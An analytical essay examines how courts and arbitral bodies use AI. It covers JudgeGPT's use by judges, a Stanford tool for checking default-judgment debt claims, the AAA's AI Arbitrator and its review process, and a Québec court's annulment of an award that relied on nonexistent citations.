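A separate classification measured how much of the decision judges handed over to the tool. In about 18% of the average judge's use, the judge asked it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the decision with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

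The model that sorted the prompts had no access to JudgeGPT's replies, so the logs show that some judges asked for a decision, but not whether the answer was right or whether the judge followed it.

Judges in the targeted arm devoted a larger share of their use to improving text and summarizing, and a smaller share to open legal questions, than judges in the generic arm. The course had recommended the first two uses as valuable and low-risk, and had warned that open questions were especially likely to produce hallucinations. A judge who asks for a better version of her own paragraph knows what it should mean and can compare the two versions, but to check an answer about the law, she may have to find and read sources she didn't know existed.

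Editing also has risks, since a model can turn "may" into "must" while smoothing a sentence, but the judge has the information she needs to notice the change.

The number of open questions can rise even as their share falls. Suppose, with invented percentages, that open questions make up half of 50 prompts in the generic arm and 30% of 200 prompts in the targeted arm. The trained judge would have asked 60 of these risky questions and the other judge 25. Training could make each use safer on average and still increase the number of wrong answers a judge receives.

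### The return on each dollar

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50. Their calculation starts with ten judges who each resolve 115 cases a month. If the tool raises this to 153.5, eight judges can do the same work. The two salaries saved come to $24,646 a year, and running the tool for eight judges costs $624. The net saving of $24,022 is 38.5 times the cost.

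No court employed fewer judges. The researchers call the result a salary-equivalent benchmark and acknowledge that the cost excludes development, maintenance and support. The cost figure also leaves out the lectures, although the estimated benefit comes from judges who attended them. At $20 per user per month instead of $6.50, the benefit-to-cost ratio falls to 11.8.

The weakest assumption is the 33% increase in each judge's output, because it comes from the doubtful district estimate. But the tool costs only $78 a year per judge, against a salary of $12,323, so an increase of about 0.6% would cover its running costs. Whether JudgeGPT is worth having therefore depends less on its price than on how many wrong decisions it causes or prevents, which the calculation leaves out.

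### A tool for checking debt claims

In California, a Stanford team has built an assistant for a much narrower job, reviewing requests for default judgment. A court can grant one when the defendant never responds to the lawsuit. Defendants respond in less than 9% of the state's debt collection cases, so usually only the court checks the creditor's papers. Court attorneys may have only a few minutes to check about a dozen legal requirements.

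Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted default judgment (*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*). In 37 cases, the court should have required the creditor to amend its papers first. Four judgments were for too much money, and the court should have refused another four altogether, for example because the claim was too old.

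Their Default Assistant covers cases brought by debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts from the original lender. It looks for defects under seven headings:

- whether the amount requested exceeds the amount in the original complaint;
- whether the file contains proof that the defendant agreed to the debt;
- whether someone with knowledge of the records has signed a sworn declaration;
- whether evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt;
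- whether evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the creditor sued within four years of it;
- whether evidence supports the debtor's last known address;
- whether the documents show every sale of the debt, from the original lender to the company now suing.

For each requirement, the software retrieves the pages that seem most relevant, and a language model (GPT-4.1) extracts quotations and tables from them. The software then looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model marks the requirement as "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes an explanation. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the original page, with the passage highlighted where possible.

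### The test with law students

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned who had the assistant. They graded the answers against the majority label from three law-student annotators per case. This is a much better standard than the court's past decisions, which the audit had shown to be unreliable.

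With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 4.9 percentage points and review time fell by 12.6 seconds, or about 26%. Accuracy rose most for the last payment date, from 78% to 88%, and the written-off balance, from 86% to 94%.

However, the published rates suggest that most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. For the last payment date, these fell from about 44 to 24 in 217 reviews. The detection rate for real defects improved much less.

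| Requirement | Defects in the reviewed cases | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Amount matches the complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Written-off balance | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Record of sales | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Students with the assistant caught 87 of 105 defects, and those without it caught 81. The whole gain came from checking the amount against the complaint. On the other requirements, students with the assistant caught 69 of 86, one fewer than the unaided students. These differences are too small to show that the assistant made anyone miss defects, but they are also little evidence that it helped find defects in general. The unaided students were already quick to reject requests, whereas the court had rejected none of 100 sampled requests on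 these grounds, although six had major defects. The assistant might therefore help a court more than it helped the students.

On most requirements, students who used the assistant were at least as accurate as the assistant alone, which suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes. Worledge and colleagues don't report how often students accepted its wrong recommendations, so the study doesn't measure over-reliance directly.

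The court was not using the assistant when they wrote the paper. They were planning a year-long study there before any permanent deployment.

### Why a cited page is quicker to check than a forecast

To check a "Satisfied" mark for the last payment date, the reviewer opens the highlighted page, reads the date and counts the years until the creditor sued. Without the highlighting, the reviewer might have to search the whole file, which averages about 55 pages. Time savings were around 30% for most requirements that involve searching many pages for a fact, but 19% for the record of sales, which takes more reasoning, and 7% for the agreement to the debt, which reviewers can usually find in one place.

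A judge can't check a risk score so easily. She can confirm from the file that a defendant missed two court dates, but not that his chance of missing another is 20%. Whether he misses the next one won't settle that either. Only a large number of similar cases can show whether the scores are accurate, and a judge with one defendant in front of her can't run that test.

How easy an output is to check therefore depends as much on the task as on the software. JudgeGPT's output is easy to check when a judge asks for a summary of a short document, and much harder when she asks who should win. Even when checking is easy, a highlighted quotation may look so convincing that the reviewer doesn't open the page it came from.

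A reviewer who checks only the citation can also miss evidence that the assistant didn't find. Suppose a debt buyer sues in February 2024, and the assistant cites a record of a payment in March 2020. The quotation is genuine and the date is within four years, so the reviewer accepts the mark. But a bank notice on another page shows that the March payment bounced. The last real payment was in June 2019, so the claim is too old. The assistant passes only four or ten pages to the model for each check, so the model may never have received the notice.

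The reviewer in this example checked the output and still made an error of omission. To catch the defect, she would have had to search the rest of the file, which is the work the assistant was meant to save her. A mark that something is missing takes longer to verify for the same reason. If the assistant reports that the file contains no proof of a sale, the reviewer can confirm this only by searching the whole file.

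In a default case, nobody appears for the defendant to point out the bounced payment, and a reviewer who has found the assistant's citations accurate for months may stop looking beyond them. Worledge and colleagues recognize that over-reliance could develop with long use, which a four-hour experiment can't show. The planned court study could test for it by having staff review a random sample of files in full without the assistant's marks, then comparing the defects they find with those found by colleagues who had the marks.

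## A draft award for a human to sign: the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The Default Assistant marks seven requirements and leaves the result to the court, whereas the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) drafts the whole decision, including the reasons and the amount. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls this the first time a major arbitral institution has deployed a tool that generates awards.

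The AAA is a US nonprofit that administers arbitrations by supplying the rules, the staff and a list of arbitrators. It launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, helped develop it, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*.

### One case from filing to signature

In an invented example, a roofer claims $60,000 that a general contractor has withheld. The contractor replies that the roofer finished 20 days late and that the contract allows a deduction of $1,000 for each day. The roofer has a letter in which the contractor's site manager extended the deadline by 15 days. The roofer should receive $55,000 if the letter counts and $40,000 if it doesn't.

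The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. The association's *AI Arbitrator* product page and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) add details about the software. Together they give roughly this sequence.

1. The roofer files a short description of the dispute and pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the roofer and, where the contract provides for AAA arbitration, handles the case under its ordinary rules.
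2. The roofer submits its argument, exhibits and legal authorities, the contractor responds, and the roofer replies. Each has ten business days for each step. There is no hearing, and neither the AI nor the human may consider anything outside these submissions.
3. The software describes each exhibit and summarizes each party's claims, with the evidence and law behind them. The parties check these summaries and can edit them.
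4. The software combines everything into a summary of the case, with a timeline and the key issues. The parties can comment, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.
5. The software selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's list. She must disclose any conflict of interest. A party can object to her on grounds such as bias, and the AAA then replaces her. (National Law Review places this step before the case summary.)
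6. The arbitrator reviews and edits the software's summaries of the key issues. The software then writes an analysis of each issue, and she gives feedback on it.
7. She goes on to the amounts, and the software drafts an award with brief reasons. She can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before she signs.

The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The arbitrator therefore has about a week for the last two steps, though she may have read the submissions earlier.

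| Material | Who sees it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of claims and exhibits | The parties and the arbitrator | The parties can edit them |
| Case summary, timeline and key issues | The parties and the arbitrator | The parties can comment, and the arbitrator can edit the key issues |
| Analysis of each issue | The arbitrator only | The arbitrator |
| Proposed amounts and draft award | The arbitrator only | The arbitrator |
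| Signed award | The parties and the arbitrator | The arbitrator, but only to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors |

The rules also let the AAA itself "review or direct the AI as needed", and don't require it to tell the parties when it does.

The parties' check works well for some errors. If the software describes the site manager's letter as "correspondence about bad weather", the roofer can correct the description before anyone relies on it. If the list of key issues omits the question of an extension, the roofer can point that out. The defendant in a default case never has this protection against omissions.

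But suppose the summaries are right, and the software's analysis then concludes that the site manager had no authority to extend the deadline. The contractor never argued this, and the roofer has emails that would answer it. The roofer doesn't see the analysis, so only the arbitrator can catch the problem. If she misses it, the roofer loses $15,000 and learns why only from the signed award, when the arbitrator can no longer reconsider her decision on the claim.

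Parties in ordinary arbitrations don't usually see the draft award either, but the arbitrator has worked out the reasons herself. An arbitrator reviewing the AI's draft may be reading the reasons for the first time.

### Consent to a "preliminary decision"

Under Rule 2, both parties consent, by choosing the process, to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision in the case". The human arbitrator then reviews that decision, revises it as needed, validates and finalizes it, and issues the award. However, the AAA says on its product page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own" and that only the human arbitrator decides the case.

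The two statements are compatible if deciding means having the final authority. The draft has no effect until the arbitrator signs it, and another rule appoints her to "hear and decide the case". But Rule 2 more accurately describes how the work is divided, with the AI reaching a result first and the human then testing it. An arbitrator who acts diligently and in good faith fully complies with the rules whether she approves every word of the draft or rewrites it.

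The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at the launch, did not include the words "revising as needed" in the same rule. A separate rule already let the arbitrator edit or rewrite the draft, so the amendment changed the description of her role more than her powers.

In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, an American Arbitration Association podcast from the launch, a host suggested that the parties were choosing to have their dispute "essentially resolved by AI". Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, said yes, but added that a human was in the loop throughout. She said arbitrators "supervise the work of the agents", the programs that carry out each step.

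ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, describes the same division of work more directly. In its service for small disputes, launched in August, the AI makes findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound before the parties receive the award.

Whether consent to such a process would satisfy a court that objects to delegation is a separate legal question.

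### What 1,500 awards can teach

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. Experts also labelled examples for it, and arbitrators and construction lawyers commented on its output.

"Trained" could mean several things here. The system is built on OpenAI's models, according to a feature in The Verge quoted in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. (The title doesn't refer to the Pakistani chatbot.) Developers can adapt a general model by adjusting its internal parameters, or leave it unchanged and supply examples and instructions with each request. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions engineered prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind Pakistan's JudgeGPT. The association doesn't appear to have published exactly how it used the awards.

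A model can learn from past awards which issues usually arise in a construction dispute, how arbitrators read common clauses and how they set out their reasons. Past awards are less useful for learning what arbitrators overlook, because an award contains the facts and arguments its author thought important and may not mention a document the author ignored. The model would also need the parties' submissions to learn from such omissions. It may have had them, since Frank Rossi, the AAA's chief operating officer, said in the podcast that the institution had documents, briefs and arguments to work with.

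Some of the awards are presumably wrong. The law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. A mistaken award therefore usually stands, whereas appeals correct some mistaken lower-court judgments. The experts who labelled the AAA's examples may have noticed bad reasoning, but a model that copied the remaining awards perfectly would also copy any mistakes left in them.

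### Human parity

The AAA's standard of accuracy is "human parity" rather than perfection, according to *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), its slides for the United Nations body on international trade law. The AAA tested the system against completed cases before the launch and continues to monitor arbitrators' edits.

A good argument for this is that a party who turns down the AI Arbitrator will usually get a human arbitrator, who also makes mistakes. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, McCormack cites the high rate at which appeal courts reverse lower courts and research suggesting errors in 3 to 5% of criminal convictions. Neither figure comes from construction arbitration, but both support the point that human decisions are an imperfect standard.

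Showing that a system has reached parity is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI reaches the same result as the original arbitrator in 80 of 100 completed cases. If a second human arbitrator, working from the same files, would have matched the original result in only 78, then the AI agrees with arbitrators about as often as they agree with each other, and the 20 cases where it differed are not necessarily mistakes.

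This would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the AI's mistakes were as harmless as the second arbitrator's. Her 22 disagreements might all be over close questions about how to read a contract, while the AI's 20 might include five cases where it missed a letter that any arbitrator would have noticed. Someone would have to read the disagreements to find out.

A model that misreads a common delay clause may also repeat the error in every case where the clause appears, whereas an arbitrator's misreading affects only her own cases. Each reviewing arbitrator sees too few of the model's drafts to notice the pattern.

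A test on completed cases would be misleading if any of them had been in the training set, because the model could do well by reproducing an award from its training data. The AAA does not appear to have published how many cases it used for testing, how it kept them separate from the training cases, how it measured agreement or what the results were.

Monitoring edits has the same weakness as any agreement rate, because arbitrators make few changes both when the drafts are good and when they approve them without checking. Greater over-reliance would therefore make the system appear more accurate.

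### The case for a narrow, cheap service

The AAA claims cost savings of 35–45% and time savings of 20–25% compared with its ordinary documents-only construction cases, but it gives no calculation for either figure. It published figures in this range in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". Its current product page calls them "early results". According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, so the original figures can't have come from completed cases under the new rules.

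The time figures are also hard to reconcile. The AAA told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. Under the rules, the deadlines for the contractor's response and the three submissions add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the parties comment on the case summary. A case could finish within 45 days only if the parties filed early or the AAA started counting later.

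If the claimed cost saving refers to the $2,500 fee, an ordinary case of this kind would cost roughly $3,850 to $4,550, so the saving would be $1,350 to $2,050. That would matter in a dispute over $20,000 but hardly at all in one over $2 million. Lawyers' fees could easily exceed that saving.

The strongest argument for the service is that it could help people who would otherwise get no decision. McCormack says that many parties can't afford to have their disputes resolved and often give up. Without an AI draft, a small subcontractor with an unpaid invoice may end up writing off the debt, and a moderately reliable decision would be better than that.

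Construction was also a sensible place to start. Rossi said that the AAA handles thousands of construction cases a year, hundreds of them on documents only, which gave the developers plenty of material. Such cases often depend on dates, invoices and contract terms, which a reviewer can check. The system avoids cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes it as a supervised workflow for a narrow group of cases, not a robot judge.

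McCormack emphasises the stage at which the software restates each party's claims and asks whether it has understood them. She cites research on procedural justice, which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they feel heard. A busy judge can't check every party's claims with them in this way. But the research is about whether people accept decisions, not whether the decisions are right, so a roofer who has approved an excellent summary of its claim may be more willing to accept a wrong award.

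Arbitrators who helped develop the system have given favourable accounts of it. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin describes joining a group of experienced construction attorneys who tested its outputs and logic during 2025. He was somewhat sceptical at first but came to trust the system, partly because the developers acted on the group's comments week after week and partly because an arbitrator would sign each award.

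Pipkin's account is good evidence that experienced people examined the product closely, but it includes no examples of the errors they found and no count of those that remained. He is one of nine arbitrators named on the product page, and the AAA published his article. Someone who has spent a year helping to fix a tool knows its weaknesses better than a newcomer, but may also be more inclined to trust it.

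### Reviewing an analysis someone else began

The review has some sensible features. The arbitrator works through the issues before she receives a finished award. If she disagrees with a finding, she can change the analysis and have the software generate it again, without rewriting everything by hand. The draft cites the record, which helps her check individual facts. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 also refer to "required key-issue feedback" that she must complete before reaching the award amounts.

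According to the same notes, the software had sometimes let arbitrators skip this feedback. Another fault had allowed the system to use an unfinished issue analysis in the award. The AAA fixed both. With so few known cases, the faults may never have affected a real award, but they show that arbitrators can miss a required review when the software meant to enforce it fails.

At every stage, though, the arbitrator responds to work the AI has already done. She edits its statement of the issues, then comments on its analysis, then reviews its draft award. The published process includes no step in which she records her own view first, although experiments suggest that seeing a wrong answer first can distort a person's judgement. Working in stages may make her even more likely to accept the draft. By the time she reads that the roofer should receive $40,000, she has already accepted the list of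 issues and the analysis of each one, so to reject the result she would have to admit that she had approved a mistake earlier.

She can also ask an AI assistant questions about the documents, which could help her find the site manager's letter in a long file. But if she uses the assistant to check the draft, she is checking one part of the system with another, and both may make the same mistake. Before the July update, the assistant sometimes gave the same answer about different documents. The notes also list a remaining fault in which a page of case highlights could wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on the highlights without opening the submissions might not notice the error.

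The claimed savings don't show how much checking arbitrators do. Suppose an ordinary case takes an arbitrator ten hours, with five spent reading the file, four writing the award and one checking it.

| Invented hours | Ordinary case | AI draft, full reading | AI draft, summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Writing or editing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 |

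An arbitrator who reads everything saves 30% of her time, and one who reads only the summaries saves 70%. A saving between the two could come from a mixture of careful and careless reviewers, or from everyone reading a little less. The largest savings require a shorter review, but savings alone don't prove that the review is shallow.

Even the first arbitrator loses a check on her reasoning when she doesn't write the award herself. If she had to explain in her own words why the extension was invalid, she might find that she couldn't, and go back to the file. She is less likely to notice this when reading a fluent draft.

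Pay could add to the pressure. The $2,500 covers the arbitrator's compensation and doesn't rise when a case is difficult. If her pay is also fixed, she earns nothing for the extra hours it takes to discard a bad draft and start again. The AAA has not explained how it calculates her pay, so it may have avoided this problem.

Rossi said in the podcast that the AAA wants to "reduce the human touch points, as much as possible". He was discussing the whole service, including help from staff, not the arbitrator's review in particular. But that review is the most expensive human work left in the process, and if the service succeeded, the AAA would always have a reason to shorten it.

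The AAA's general guidance from March 2025 requires arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). The AAA also gives arbitrators who work on AI-led cases special training in reviewing AI analyses. But a lawyer writing on Mondaq objects that it has published no firm guidance on how deeply they must review the submissions and the draft. He also asks how involved arbitrators will be once a high volume of cases becomes routine.

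That question will matter more as arbitrators gain experience. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) announces a survey, conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not. Experience may have taught them that the tools are reliable, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to use it. In either case, an arbitrator will probably be less suspicious of the fiftieth draft she reviews than of the first, and more likely to miss a rare error.

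The parties have little chance of discovering how carefully the arbitrator worked. They agree not to call her or the AAA's staff to testify in any legal proceeding about the arbitration. They can request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are privileged or confidential, and the rules do not specify whether it would release an AI draft. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know in each case whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. They could learn this by comparing the draft with the signed award, but if the arbitrator had changed nothing, the comparison would not show whether she had read the file.

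### One known case

The AI Arbitrator had one case on its docket in February 2026, three months after its launch, The Verge reported. Quinn Emanuel says the slow start is partly because both parties must agree to use it. Rossi had expected some reluctance and said he didn't know whether anybody wanted to be the first user. For comparison, parties filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the AAA in 2025, according to the association's *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*.

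No later count of cases or awards appears to be public. The AAA also doesn't appear to have published how often arbitrators edit or reject the drafts, how long they spend on them, or how often the winning party changes after review. There seems to be no independent evaluation either, so nobody outside the AAA can estimate whether arbitrators rely on the drafts too much or too little. These gaps don't imply that the AAA is hiding poor results, because with so few cases, some of the figures might be meaningless or might identify the parties.

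The AAA could test the review step on completed cases, without waiting for new ones, by planting errors in the drafts and giving them to arbitrators who had not seen the originals. One draft might count the days of delay correctly but ignore a letter from the site manager. Another might add up the invoices wrongly. The share of errors the arbitrators caught and the number of correct findings they wrongly changed would be a far better measure of the human check than an edit rate.

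The service still appears to be limited to construction disputes, although the AAA plans to expand it. At the launch, the AAA announced that it would add industries, other types of case and higher-value claims (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). In May 2026, Quinn Emanuel expected the service to cover other types of case later in the year. The July 2026 release notes limit the platform to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California. In September, *Keeping Up With The Machines* still described it as a tool for documents-only construction disputes.

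The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that it expects to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes. Consent would mean something different there, because a phone customer usually accepts whatever arbitration clause the contract contains, whereas two construction companies can each decide whether a cheap award is worth the risk. The present rules let a respondent decline the AI process even when its contract requires AAA arbitration, but they also recognize agreements to use the AI Arbitrator. They don't specify whether someone who accepted an AI Arbitrator clause years earlier could still refuse the process when a dispute arose.

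### A forecast from the same system

In March 2026 the AAA announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to predict a decision. One party uploads its material, comments on the software's analysis and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The opposing party does not take part, and no human arbitrator reviews the result. In its original press release, the American Arbitration Association (2026) offered the simulator for commercial and construction disputes, but the version on its website mentions only construction.

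The AAA suggests that parties use the simulator to plan their strategy, prepare for mediation or decide whether to settle. It could help a party recognize that its case is weak before spending money. But the forecast depends on what the user provides. If the roofer uploads its invoices without the contractor's evidence of delay, the simulator might predict an award of the full $60,000. The roofer might then refuse a settlement offer of $57,000, although even with the letter it is entitled to only $55,000.

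The roofer might also show the forecast to the contractor. The $60,000 figure could anchor their negotiation, and it would carry the name of the institution that would administer the arbitration if the talks failed. The contractor could respond with a simulation based on its own documents that predicts $40,000. The two forecasts would differ mostly because they were based on different documents.

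A party that does go on to arbitration can rehearse with the simulator. Suppose the roofer tests ten versions of its position statement and files the one that produced the highest simulated award. Some of the increase would come from a better statement, for instance one that puts the site manager's letter first. Some would be luck, since a model can give slightly different answers to similar texts, and would not carry over to the real case. The rest would come from phrasing that raises the simulated award without making the claim stronger. The arbitrator would then receive a draft based on a submission that one party had tuned to the system, and she wouldn't see the nine discarded versions.

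In its slides, the AAA acknowledges that parties already use AI to simulate outcomes and warns of an imbalance if the rules restrict only arbitrators. There could also be an imbalance between the parties, because a large contractor with frequent disputes can learn what the model responds to, while a roofer with one claim has little reason to. The lawyer on Mondaq similarly worries that AI arbitration may favour parties with the resources to understand how it works.

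A party might try to file the forecast itself. The AI-led rules prohibit parties from using a non-binding arbitration award as evidence elsewhere. They contain no similar ban on simulated decisions, though the simulator's terms might include one. If the arbitrator saw that the roofer's forecast and the AI's draft both reached $55,000, she might treat the match as confirmation, even though the same system had produced both.

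## An award annulled for reliance on AI: ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

Unlike parties who choose the AI Arbitrator, the parties to a dispute over a Québec health-care contract had not agreed to have software draft their award. The losing side came to believe that an AI tool had written the arbitrator's reasons. On 22 April 2026, the Québec Superior Court annulled the award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has annulled an AI-drafted award.

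### Five sources that led nowhere

Justice Martin Sheehan sets out the facts in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults under contract with a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period from 2019 to 2022 in which it had beds available but was not paid. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021.

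A national agreement between the health minister and ARIHQ, the association that represents providers like Osman, allowed 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024, almost three years after the refusal. The arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025. On 8 August, he dismissed the claim as late.

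Osman and ARIHQ had argued that the 90-day limit was void. Québec's Civil Code gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different limitation period. The arbitrator replied that the clause was a contractual forfeiture, a different kind of deadline that the parties were free to set. He relied on five sources in his own analysis.

| Source cited in the award | What it supposedly supported | What the court found |
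|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article under the name of Frédéric Bachand | Forfeiture rests on freedom of contract | Nobody could find the article |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal decision | Clear and reasonable forfeiture clauses are valid | The citation leads to a different case |
| A 2011 Superior Court decision | Courts must respect a negotiated forfeiture | The citation leads to a different case |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal decision | Such clauses are valid in collective agreements | The citation leads to a different case |
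| A 2018 arbitration award | An arbitral tribunal accepted a 30-day contractual limit | A Québec legal publisher confirmed that the award doesn't exist |

A real decision with a number similar to the last one concerns a 30-day limit, but that limit came from the Labour Code, not a contract. Errors like this are hard to notice because they resemble something real. The losing side discovered the problem when it tried to look up the citations, which neither party had raised in argument, according to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*.

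### Why a legal error would not have been enough

Québec's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court annul an award only in these situations:

- a party lacked the capacity to agree to arbitration, or the arbitration agreement is invalid;
- the appointment of the arbitrator or the arbitration procedure did not follow the rules that applied to it;
- a party did not receive proper notice or could not present its case;
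- the award decides something outside the arbitration agreement;
- the law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or the award is contrary to public policy.

The list does not include mistakes of law. A court may not review whether the arbitrator was right, so a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stands. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the award nevertheless violated public policy, because parties can't change the rule on limitation periods. Justice Sheehan rejected the argument. The public policy ground concerns the result of an award, so misreading a mandatory rule is not enough unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles.

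So the award would probably have survived if the arbitrator had read four genuine cases and misunderstood all of them. People who agree to arbitration accept that their chosen arbitrator may make mistakes, but they do not agree to let someone or something else do his reasoning for him. Osman and ARIHQ's successful argument was therefore about procedure. The court described its steps roughly as follows.

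1. Parties to an arbitration can choose who decides, for instance because of that person's expertise. They are entitled to expect a decision from the person they chose.
2. Writing reasons is part of deciding. Justice Sheehan cites a Court of Appeal judgment which observes that decision-makers often discover a mistaken first impression only when they try to justify it in writing.
3. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and the purpose of this duty is to ensure that the award reflects their opinions alone.
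4. An arbitrator may therefore have help, but may not hand over the drafting of the reasons to a third party. The same applies to software.
5. Every source that supported the arbitrator's own analysis was fictitious. On the balance of probabilities, he had delegated his authority and had not reviewed the result.
6. This was a serious breach of the agreed procedure, and it probably had a significant effect on the outcome.

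The law firm Gowling WLG describes the case as one about procedural fairness. That is broadly right, but Osman and ARIHQ had withdrawn their separate claim that the arbitrator violated their right to be heard. The court annulled the award under the second ground in the list above.

Santé Québec objected that the code doesn't list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Justice Sheehan agreed but thought this did not settle whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure. Santé Québec also argued that a court shouldn't find that the arbitrator had used AI without expert evidence. Justice Sheehan answered that a civil case requires only proof on a balance of probabilities, and that anyone could see that the citation numbers led to unrelated cases.

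The authority's remaining argument relied on Federal Court cases about Chinook, software that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. The court had rejected applicants' complaints that the software made the decisions. But the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had decided, and according to the immigration department, Chinook is an Excel-based display tool with no AI for decision-making.

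### Did the arbitrator delegate, or fail to check?

The fifth step is the weakest. False citations are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence about who reached the decision. The same five footnotes could come from an arbitrator who gave software the file and signed whatever it produced, or from one who decided the case himself, wrote his reasons, and then asked software for authorities to support them.

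An account of the second kind appears in a reader comment on Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a news report on the judgment. The comment is posted under the arbitrator's name, though nothing on the page confirms who wrote it. The commenter claims that he wrote the whole award alone and later added references that others had offered him. He says he trusted the support he had asked for and had no formal method of checking it. He doesn't mention AI. He adds that a duty of reserve had kept him from correcting the court's premises.

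If this account is accurate, the arbitrator relied too much on someone else's citations but made the decision himself. The court might still have annulled the award, because an arbitrator who cites cases he has never read has not really tested his reasons. But "delegation" would be an odd name for that fault. Justice Sheehan had not heard this version when he decided, and his inference was reasonable on the evidence before him.

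The sixth step is also in some tension with an earlier part of the judgment. When he rejected the public policy argument, Justice Sheehan noted that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar requirement in a construction contract, which gave the contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the right to sue did not arise until the contractor gave notice, so the clause did not shorten the limitation period. An arbitrator who had searched properly could have found this genuine authority and dismissed Osman's claim anyway.

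The finding about the outcome may still be right. The award referred to forfeiture, and Justice Sheehan thought that only a statute could create one, so the invented sources supported a theory that real ones would have undermined. He also mentioned an argument that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion in a dispute on the same issue. The result was therefore open. His test was also fairly easy to meet, since he asked whether a party could reasonably believe that a more thorough review would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

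Other courts may require more to annul an award. Wolters Kluwer explains that Québec's ground for annulment closely matches one in the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template for national arbitration statutes. Courts that apply such provisions usually look for a serious defect, and some ask whether the outcome would have been different without it, which would have been harder for Osman to prove.

### What the court left open

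Justice Sheehan was careful not to ban AI. Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may get help with citations, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool. An award might stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court would have to consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award.

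He also left open what should happen on an appeal, where a court can examine the merits and might uphold a correct decision despite the procedural breach. A court hearing an application for annulment can't do that, because the rule that protects awards from review on the merits also bars it from considering whether the award was correct. It may therefore have to annul a correct award because of a procedural breach.

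There is no public sign of an appeal. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026), a summary dated 3 July, mentions none. The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, so they had to start the arbitration again more than four years after the authority's refusal.

### LaPaglia v. Valve: suspicion without false citations

A year earlier, an American consumer named John LaPaglia had made a similar allegation with much less evidence. He had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game store Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to vacate the award, claiming that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by outsourcing the decision to AI.

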